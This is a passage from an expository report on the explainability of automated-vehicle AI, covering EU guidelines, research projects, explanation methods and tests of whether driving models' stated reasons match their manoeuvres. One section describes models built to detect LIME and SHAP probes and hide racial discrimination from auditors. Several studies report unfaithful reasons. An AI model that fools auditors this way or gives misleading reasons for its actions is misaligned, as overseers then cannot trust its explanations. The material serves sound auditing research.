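An approval authority has to judge more than one incident, so it needs to know how often such stops occur, how the manufacturer weighed them against missed pedestrians, and whether the corrected software needs new tests. An investigator needs a record with exact times, and an insurer needs evidence of whether a defect caused the injury. Fernández Llorca and Gómez pointed out that if the passenger claims compensation, she would need much the same information and expertise as an auditor, at considerable cost. They thought it would be fairer to victims to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that could not explain the stop would then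 risk losing the case, which would give it a stronger reason to avoid black-box systems than the guidelines do.

The interests of people inside and outside the vehicle can also conflict. If pedestrians know that an automated vehicle will always stop for them, some may step out in front of it whenever they like and delay its passengers. A full public explanation of when the vehicle yields would make it easier for pedestrians to do this. This is an example of the misuse that the AI HLEG had warned about in its draft.

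The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief by the same two researchers, argued for making explainability a condition of type approval, the certification a vehicle design needs before sale. The researchers conceded that this would require new test procedures, methods and metrics.

### AITHENA and AI4CCAM

Two European research projects then tried to produce some of the missing tools. *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025) summarised the results of AITHENA, an EU-funded project to develop explainable AI for connected and automated transport. It produced a checklist for developers and regulators, a set of performance indicators for explainable AI, and model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model for different readers. The project tested its methods on perception,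 awareness of the traffic situation, decision-making and traffic management. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the work on decision-making aimed to explain why a vehicle makes specific driving decisions.

AITHENA divided transparency into four parts: which inputs influenced a decision, how the model processes them, where the data came from, and how to adapt explanations to different audiences. It called the last part "communication", but the guidelines put adapting explanations under explainability, so a developer could meet one definition of communication without meeting the other.

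Wijbenga and colleagues recommended compulsory documentation for every AI system used in automated transport. It would include the origin of the data sets and a ranking of features by their importance to the model. Developers would also list each explanation method they used, what they learned from it, and whether it explains a single decision or the model's general behaviour. Regulators would receive the full technical documentation and audit trails, while laypeople would receive a simpler account.

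These proposals are far more specific than the guidelines. An inspector could easily check whether the documents exist, but their value is harder to judge. A ranking of features suits a loan application better than a camera image, which has no ready-made list of features to rank. A list of explanation methods also does not show that any of them gave a correct answer. Wijbenga and colleagues warned that explanations produced after the event may not fully reveal a model's logic.

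They also expected automated driving systems to keep learning from new data after approval, and saw this as a serious difficulty for regulators. Fernández Llorca and Gómez had thought continuous learning on the road unlikely because of the cost and the danger. Such learning could make a sudden stop harder to investigate, because investigators may have no copy of the model as it was at the time. If the model changes only through recorded updates, they can rerun the version that was in the vehicle.

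The other project, AI4CCAM, focused on pedestrians and cyclists. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023), it based its method on the Joint Research Centre's 2021 report and the 2019 guidelines. CCAM, the European partnership for connected, cooperative and automated mobility, reports that the project delivered five AI models, 13 scenarios for testing AI, and three virtual-reality experiments as part of its work on how people react to approaching automated vehicles. The project also published a white paper on transparency as an ethical requirement.

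CCAM credits all five models with bringing explainability to automated driving, but by its own descriptions only one, Scene Explain, produces explanations. The others predict how people and cars will move, or separate the objects in an image. Because Scene Explain works from structured data about the scene, it could presumably explain that a vehicle stopped because a pedestrian was ahead, but not why the network had mistaken a plastic sheet for a pedestrian. The virtual-reality experiments address the behaviour of people outside the vehicle, which the Joint Research Centre's researchers had found neglected. The number of models and experiments does not show whether they helped anyone understand a vehicle better.

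### Explainability requirements at Daimler Truck

Before engineers can build an explanation into a vehicle, someone has to specify what it should contain. This is the job of requirements engineering, the part of software development that involves finding out what a system must do, writing it down and checking the result. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) studied how well the usual requirements engineering techniques work for explainability. They recruited eight practitioners, all engineers or researchers, through contacts at Daimler Truck and had them work on Active Side Guard Assist, a real driver-assistance feature. Six had four to six years' experience with AI, and two had less.

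The participants worked in three groups and spoke their thoughts aloud. In the first session, each group used a different technique (interviews, brainstorming or task analysis) to find out what explanations the feature should provide. The researchers and participants merged the results into one document. The participants then changed groups and wrote specifications as structured sentences, diagrams of how people use the system, or graphs of how its goals depend on one another. Finally, they checked the requirements through user feedback, step-by-step walkthroughs and a comparison with the law. The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions and sorted the difficulties into themes.

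Participants first had trouble with the word "explanation", which they understood differently depending on their background and role. In brainstorming, they turned to familiar subjects such as performance and safety. When they wrote specifications, explainability overlapped with transparency, fairness and accountability, and they did not know how to make it measurable. This also weakened the checks, in which participants often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help a driver. Regulation came up only in the legal comparison, where participants struggled with abstract terms and the conflict between transparency and confidentiality, and had no lawyer to ask.

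Habiba and colleagues present these findings as preliminary. Eight people at one company cannot represent the industry, and the study did not compare explainability with another requirement that is hard to measure, such as ease of use, so some of the difficulties may have little to do with explainability. The researchers plan to develop a new framework for such requirements, so they have some interest in finding the existing techniques inadequate. Even so, the participants' confusion about what an explanation is and whom it is for is significant, because they were experienced and working on a feature they knew, seven years after the guidelines.

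The distinction between audiences would help with part of this problem. Engineers could require, for example, that within two seconds of every automatic stop the display names the type of object detected, and that nine out of ten drivers in a trial can then say why the truck braked. They could test both requirements, but the display might pass and still give the wrong reason, if it named a cyclist when the network had reacted to a shadow beside her.

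## Why neural networks are hard to explain

Engineers must find the true reason for an automatic stop before they can display it, but a neural network contains no statement of its reasons for them to copy. Giving outsiders access to the network would not change this, although it would help with other kinds of opacity. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds: secrecy, the audience's lack of expertise, and the way machine-learning models themselves work.

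### What disclosure can cure

Disclosing a system's code removes secrecy, whether the organisation wanted to protect a product or stop people from gaming the system. Disclosure helps less when people lack expertise. Most drivers cannot read computer code, but an engineer or a consumer organisation can read it for them.

When a model is itself opaque, engineers understand its decisions hardly better than drivers do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Alpamayo, a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, as open source, with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights, that training sets). Although these numbers are public, even an expert cannot tell from them why the model brakes. Disclosure does at least let outsiders run the model on their own images and see what it does.

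The guidelines deal with all three. Audits address secrecy, and explanations suited to their audience address the lack of expertise. The black-box clause, which accepts that an explanation is not always possible, makes sense only for opacity in the model itself. A manufacturer that relies on it should therefore have to show that it is unable, not just unwilling, to explain a decision.

### A network with two hidden units

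A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units between the inputs and the output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

The expression max(0, …) means that a unit passes on its result if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero. Many real networks use units of exactly this type. Here are four calculations:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
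|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising x1 by one raises the output by one in the first two rows and lowers it by one in the last two. The effect of x1 depends on whether x1 is larger than x2, so neither of its weights (+1 in the first unit and −1 in the second) shows what x1 does.

This network is still easy to explain as a whole. It calculates how far apart the two inputs are, and anyone who notices this can predict every output. But they have to consider both units together to notice it.

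The network reduces to two simple formulas. Its output is x1 − x2 when h1 is active and x2 − x1 when h2 is active. Larger networks of this type also reduce to a simple formula for each combination of active and inactive units, but each additional unit can double the number of combinations. Twenty units allow up to about a million combinations, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations never occur (in the small network, the two units are never active at once), but for a large network nobody can list the ones that do.

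### From thousands of weights to billions

Neural networks that steer vehicles have grown from tens of thousands of weights to billions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 system that turned camera and laser range finder images into steering commands. It had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, which makes about 36,600 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026), a Japanese report on an industry conference, says a version of Alpamayo announced in August 2026 has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion to fit in a car. Reading those 2 billion numbers at one per second, without stopping, would take a person about 63 years.

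Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because their quantities have no clear meaning. Large conventional programs run to millions of lines, but a person wrote each line for some purpose and usually gave its quantities names, such as "speed" or "distance". In a camera image, x1 is the brightness of a single point. It has no fixed meaning, since a pedestrian may appear anywhere, and the units further in have no names either. A complete account of one braking decision would list billions of multiplications, so anyone writing a short account has to decide which ones mattered and leave out nearly all the rest.

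### Requirements that lead to no line of code

This is a particular problem for safety engineers, who divide broad written requirements into ones precise enough to program and link each to its code and tests. The links help them find requirements that have not been implemented and code that no requirement calls for. After a failure, engineers can follow the links back to establish whether the requirement was wrong or the code failed to meet it.

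In the emergency brake described earlier, the rule to brake when the score exceeds 0.8 and less than one second remains takes a line or two of ordinary code. Recognising pedestrians takes the entire network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, explains that data determine the behaviour of a machine-learning component, whereas instructions determine that of classical software. The nearest thing to a detailed specification of "pedestrian" is therefore a collection of labelled pictures. If none of them shows a person with a large umbrella, the network can give such a person a score of 0.4 without breaking any written rule.

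Delseny and colleagues also list three sources of error in a trained model. The type of model may be unable to represent the task properly, the training examples are only a sample of what the system will meet, and the training procedure may not find the best weights. Any of these could have produced the score of 0.4, and an engineer cannot tell which by looking at the weights. The remedies differ. For example, more pictures will not help much if the type of model is wrong.

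Better requirements can solve only part of this. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020) that nobody can completely define the conditions in which an automated vehicle will operate, since anything physically possible can happen on a road. Even on a motorway, designers may overlook extreme weather or a cyclist who should not be there. Engineers therefore test typical situations and leave countless others untested.

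With ordinary code, they can partly make up for this by reading it. The code shows, for example, that the braking rule will treat a score of 0.9 the same in a snowstorm as in sunshine. Nobody can read a network to find out what score it will give in the snowstorm. Small changes to a picture can also matter. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that misses pedestrians because of noise in the image. More testing reduces the uncertainty, and some engineers would rely on it instead of explanations, but a successful test is weaker evidence about similar cases than it would be for a program that people can read.

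### Modular and end-to-end driving software

The developers of the shuttle that stopped for a plastic sheet could locate the error because the software produced a score for the sheet and passed it to a separate planning program. Kapse counts this among the key advantages of modular software, which handles tasks such as perception and planning in separate parts. In a purely end-to-end model, an investigator would find only a picture and a command to brake, with nothing readable in between.

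She could cover the sheet in the recorded picture and run the model again to learn whether the sheet had caused the stop. She would still not know whether the model had classified it as a person or as a solid object, and it may have done neither. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers usually train such models, first to copy human drivers and then, through rewards in simulation and rare real situations, to drive more safely. The model may have braked only because drivers in the training data had braked in scenes that looked similar.

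Manufacturers accept this loss because modular software also has serious weaknesses. Engineers cannot write rules for every rare situation, and one module's mistake can cause errors in all the modules after it. Kapse adds that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label, such as "pedestrian". Other details the planning module might need, such as the fact that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, are lost. A system trained as a whole can retain whatever details improve the driving, including those nobody thought to create a label for.

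Tesla made this change in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, and version 14 is about 30 times as large. By early 2026, the software was in use in North America, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, with a driver who supervises and remains responsible. Other carmakers are following. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put software from Wayve, a developer of end-to-end driving models, into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

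Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis, chose a hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its components together but also has them produce descriptions that people can read, including a list of objects and a map of the road. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it. An investigator can use the descriptions to find out whether the software had listed a pedestrian. They are less conclusive than in a strictly modular system, because Waymo's components also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no readable meaning. If the car brakes when the list of objects shows nothing ahead, the cause may lie in those numbers.

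NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end model with a conventional program. In the design Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a monitor estimates the model's confidence and hands control to the conventional program if that confidence drops. Engineers can trace what the conventional program does, so the system is easiest to explain when the model is least confident. This helps less when the model is confident and wrong, as the shuttle's network was when it gave a plastic sheet a score of 0.85. At the 2026 conference, NVIDIA presented a version in which the model and the conventional program each propose a path and a further layer chooses between them, which could catch some of these errors.

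The term "end-to-end" reveals little about how much of a system's workings an investigator can read. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it both for systems that report what they have detected and for systems that do not. An Understanding AI article argues that *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A regulator would learn more by asking which intermediate results a vehicle produces and whether the driving decision depends on them.

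### Rudin's case for interpretable models

According to the guidelines, making a system more explainable may make it less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). The guidelines do not strictly contradict her, since they use the word "may". But she thinks the belief in a trade-off does a great deal of damage, because people who expect one never try to build an interpretable model and so never find out whether it would have been good enough.

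Rudin's best-known evidence concerns predictions of whether people will be arrested again after their release. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that considers more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Both tools had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Florida data.

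The three rules may look like a rule of thumb, but CORELS finds them by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the smallest reduction in error for which the algorithm will add a rule. If λ is 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. λ thus specifies how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. The guidelines' pilot assessment list lacked such a figure in its request for the simplest model possible.

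A simple model also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if 1 per cent of the entries in COMPAS surveys are wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

COMPAS, however, is a poor stand-in for a neural network, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin herself believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her comparison therefore shows that the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model, but not whether a more complicated model would have done better. Other studies she cites address that question, and found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who did not work on CORELS, reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of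 Predicting Recidivism* (2018). A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes. She was judging her own team's approach, but others had chosen the data set and task.

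Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. A comparison on fixed data would not show this benefit.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate, interpretable models. When data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible for predicting reoffending, where chance plays a large part and no known model is right much more than two-thirds of the time. For any particular task it is only a conjecture, and the set is least likely to include a simple model when complicated models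 far outperform simple ones.

She proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would suit the guidelines well because it would restore the question about simpler models that the expert group dropped in 2020 and require a numerical answer.

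### Does the argument carry over to camera images?

Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or debt. She accepts that for images, a short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless and deep learning is much more accurate than other methods. She instead proposes redesigning the network so that part of its reasoning is visible.

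In Rudin's example, a network for identifying birds learns a set of prototypes, small parts of training pictures such as the head of a blue jay. In a new picture, it looks for parts that resemble the prototypes, scores each resemblance and adds up the weighted scores for each species. The prototypes it displays are the ones that determined its answer. Rudin describes such networks as about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues derived them. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, reports a loss of accuracy of at most 3.5 percentage points on photographs of 200 species.

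Three or four more mistakes in every hundred pictures hardly matter to a birdwatcher but could be serious in a car, although a car takes many successive pictures of each pedestrian and can recover from an error in one of them. The bird photographs are also much easier to analyse than a street at night, where several people may be far away, partly hidden and moving. The explanation remains incomplete, because an ordinary neural network still calculates how similar two parts are. The display might show that a plastic sheet resembled a prototype of a coat without showing whether the colour or the outline was responsible.

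High test accuracy can be misleading. Rudin cites a network for X-ray images that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. Such a network may perform well at the hospital that supplied the images but poorly elsewhere. An interpretable model that scored slightly lower at that hospital could be more accurate at another.

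Published driving figures do not settle the question either. Waymo, whose hybrid system produces readable intermediate results, reported in December 2025 that it had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. For Tesla's end-to-end software, Nebot and Berrio Perez cite the company's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision, about seven times the 0.7 million for an American benchmark. But many cars in the benchmark are old and lack modern safety features. Compared with human-driven Teslas that have these features, the software travels only 1.7 times as far per major collision.

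Waymo's larger figure does not prove that its more readable design is safer. The companies count different kinds of crash, on different roads, and Tesla's figure describes the software together with a human who can intervene. Waymo also uses laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, which could account for much of the difference. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told the news site Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". But *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no figures to support this and notes that stricter standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals. To measure how readable intermediate results affect safety, a manufacturer would have to run both designs with the same sensors on the same roads and publish the results.

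## Explanation methods and how far they can be trusted

A manufacturer whose car uses a black-box neural network can still try to explain the network's decisions afterwards with a separate method. The 2019 guidelines encouraged research on these post-hoc explanations but described explaining neural networks as an open challenge. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) found more than 100 explanation methods in 30 recent surveys of the field. But it is still difficult to establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed.

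### How the main methods work

A saliency map is a copy of the input picture marking the areas that mattered most to the output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, which a computer can find for all pixels at once by working backwards through the layers. Other versions alter the calculation to get clearer maps. Guided Backpropagation drops negative values on the way back, while Grad-CAM uses one of the last layers to mark whole regions. Like Rudin's prototypes, a map can mark an object without showing which of its features mattered.

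LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's layers. The software divides the picture into patches and makes, say, 1,000 copies, greying out a different random set of patches in each. It runs the network on all the copies and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. In this formula, each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and these amounts are the explanation. The formula approximates the network only for pictures close to this one, and a second run with other random patches can produce different amounts.

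Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the winnings are the rise in a score and the members are the cues that caused it. Suppose that a car's braking score is 0.1 with no cue, 0.7 with a pedestrian, 0.2 with a wet road and 0.9 with both. The contribution of each cue depends on which one comes first:

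| Order | Pedestrian adds | Wet road adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Wet road first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value. For n cues, the value of cue i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of cues that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of cues in the group, and v(S) is the score when only those cues are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the cues in S come before i. With two cues, the fraction is always ½, so the pedestrian gets ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65.

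The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, as Shapley values always do. But they don't show that the cues reinforce each other. Alone, the pedestrian adds 0.6 and the wet road adds 0.1, which makes 0.7. The remaining 0.1 comes from the combination, and the formula splits it equally between the two cues.

Twenty cues can form more than a million groups, so SHAP, the most popular software for calculating Shapley values, often estimates them from a sample of groups. It also has to simulate the absence of a cue, usually by filling in values from other cases.

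A counterfactual explanation, the type that the Commission's panel recommended for vehicles in 2020, starts from the decision rather than the score. The software searches for the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. If the car brakes at scores above 0.8, the score of 0.9 triggers the brakes. On a dry road the score would have been 0.7, so the explanation is that the car would not have braked if the road had been dry. It also would not have braked without the pedestrian, so the choice of explanation depends on how the software measures the size of a change. Some programs return several counterfactuals rather than selecting one.

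Generated text is the easiest kind of explanation for a driver to read. Developers train a neural network on driving scenes paired with written reasons, and it learns to produce similar sentences for new scenes. Training rewards sentences that resemble the examples, which does not ensure that they describe how the network produced the decision to brake.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

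Many definitions of an explanation require only that it help somebody understand, and a plausible falsehood can seem to do that. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) therefore proposes making correctness part of the definition. Correctness is hard to check because nobody has the true explanation of a network's output for comparison, so researchers look for signs that an explanation cannot be right.

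Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised the best-known check of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output. They redrew the saliency map after each step until none of the training was left. A network in this state cannot recognise anything, so a faithful map should look very different from the original. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the edges in the picture, which do not depend on the network.

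Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. These networks don't learn what a bird looks like, so their maps should not highlight the bird. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents both checks as minimum conditions for any explanation method.

Later work improved the methods and questioned the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes another popular technique whose maps still showed a bird after several rounds of scrambling, and a modified version that removed much of the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images used. When the images contained more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed. Its 2018 failure is therefore weaker evidence against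 the method than it first appeared, but still a good reason not to trust a map merely because it looks sensible.

The check has since become fairly routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image model, finds little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling, and concludes that the maps mark what the model uses. This conclusion goes too far, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong area.

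### Methods that disagree and models that deceive

The braking example is simple enough to compare three methods by hand. The Shapley values make the pedestrian more than four times as important as the wet road. The counterfactual may mention only the road. LIME's result depends on how much weight each case is given. If cases that lack one cue count half as much as the original, and the case that lacks both counts a quarter as much, LIME gives the pedestrian about 0.67 and the road 0.17, which no longer add up to 0.8. All three results are arithmetically correct, and they differ because each method measures something different. A manufacturer could pick whichever result suited it, and an investigator who received only that one would not know what the others would have shown.

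In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction, and named this the disagreement problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as one of many criticisms. Disagreement alone does not show which explanation is wrong, or whether any of them is.

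Another criticism on their list is that explanation methods can be deliberately deceived. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on artificial cases, such as a loan application with some of the entries replaced. Many of these cases look odd because the replaced entries may not fit the rest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could detect such cases. The models based their decisions on race when a case looked real, but on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Because the explanation methods relied on the artificial cases, they could report the harmless feature and miss the discrimination.

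A carmaker would have to do this on purpose, much as some manufacturers once programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test. The danger is therefore mainly for auditors. An auditor learns little from a dishonest company's explanations, but one who can run the model on real cases may notice that it treats similar people differently.

### From steering networks to written reasons

In an early test of saliency maps on cars, Kim and Canny (2017, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*) trained a network to predict steering from a front camera. The network divided each picture into a grid of 200 positions and gave each position an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It used these weights to predict steering, so a map of them shows part of the network's own calculation rather than an outside guess about where it got its information.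 Adding the weights did not noticeably reduce steering accuracy.

Kim and Canny then tested whether the highlighted regions mattered by blacking out one at a time and measuring whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of driving videos, 62 and 58 per cent of the regions had no real effect. Removing these regions from the map left a simpler and more accurate explanation. The test is crude, since a network may react strangely to a blacked-out patch of road, but it is much better than judging a map by eye.

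A year later, Kim, Canny and others added written explanations. They collected driving videos along with people's descriptions of what the driver was doing and why, and trained a network to write similar sentences. The people describing the videos had only watched them, so even the training examples gave a viewer's interpretation of the driver's reasons.

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and the car's recent movements, write one or more sentences about the situation, and produce a trajectory, the path planned for the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model of this type, gives reasons such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." This seems to satisfy the explainability clause, because it is timely and a layperson can understand it.

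### Do the reasons match the manoeuvre?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked by hand 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Reasons for keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, and one person did most of the labelling, so these figures do not predict how often the model errs in everyday driving.

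However, the mismatched trajectories were more often unsafe (seven of 26) than the matching ones (two of 74). Software that compares the reason with the trajectory could therefore warn of some dangerous plans, whether or not the reason influenced the plan. The best version Yu and colleagues built caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made a narrower comparison. They selected cases in which a model had stated that it would move left or right, and looked at which side its trajectory ended on:

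| Model | Driving data | Trajectory matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo's statements did about as well as a coin toss would have. The method may exaggerate the problem, because Alpamayo often announces small movements within its lane, and a car that moves slightly to the left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. Yu and colleagues found that their own software worked better when it measured the trajectory relative to the lane. Even so, their figure of 26 mismatches in 100 is too high for a driver or an investigator to trust a stated reason without checking it.

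### Do the reasons cause the manoeuvre?

A driving model's stated reason can match its manoeuvre without having influenced it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that some of them produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual information, and that the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. Both may therefore change when a pedestrian appears. To find out whether the text affects the trajectory, researchers have to change the text while keeping everything else the same.

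*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at Uber, tested whether the reasons that driving models give affect how they drive. In a simulator, the reasons given by a model called ORION matched its actions better than those of another model, Alpamayo. The researchers then took a reason that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at other moments on an empty road. This shortened the planned path in 81.9 per cent of cases. Shuffling the words into an unreadable order shortened it in 81.4 per cent, and repeating the single word "depicts" did so in 90.4 per cent. The text influenced the driving regardless of its meaning, so ORION's apparently good explanations were not faithful.

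Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. When the researchers inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, although the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Text about accelerating lengthened its planned path. The researchers also placed obstacles in the simulation and inserted text describing the road as clear. With its own reasons, the model stopped every time. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, but still stopped for a car that filled the lane.

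Manalu and colleagues found a weaker effect. They rewrote the models' reasons and compared the change in trajectory with the change from blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Changing the meaning of the reasons had 14 to 19 per cent as much effect as blanking the cameras for Alpamayo 1.5, and about 3 per cent as much for AutoVLA and ORION. For those two models, deleting the reasons or replacing them with meaningless symbols had about 16 per cent as much effect. When the researchers edited an object out of the camera images, the models stopped mentioning it, but the new trajectory did not always follow the new reason.

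The results for Alpamayo conflict less than they appear to. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in a simulator whose images differed from its training data, mostly on empty roads, where little in the images could outweigh the text. They regard the effect sizes they measured as an upper limit. On real images, the text apparently has some influence, but much less than the images do. An investigator could treat a reason Alpamayo gives as a clue to its behaviour, but not as the cause.

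The trials with the pedestrian show that a closer link between text and driving also carries a risk, because a false sentence can cause a collision when the text controls the car. Without that control, however, the text is useless as an explanation. A manufacturer that wants faithful reasons therefore also needs an independent check on whether they are true.

Developers can train a model to give better reasons for its actions, but the usual training does not reliably achieve this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 outputs of Alpamayo before and after further training that rewarded good driving. The trajectories often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with an additional reward for reasons that fitted the scene, one another and the manoeuvre. This raised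 their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over the best existing method and by 18 per cent over training on trajectories alone. They concede that a model could pass these checks and still choose its path on some other basis.

An approval authority could not infer from a model's good answers to questions about causes that it would drive accordingly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better trajectories when the researchers changed the scene in the same way.

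### Evidence from inside the network

Since the guidelines appeared, researchers have also made progress in studying a network's internal numbers directly. A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a particular fact from those numbers, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change that information and see how the output changes.

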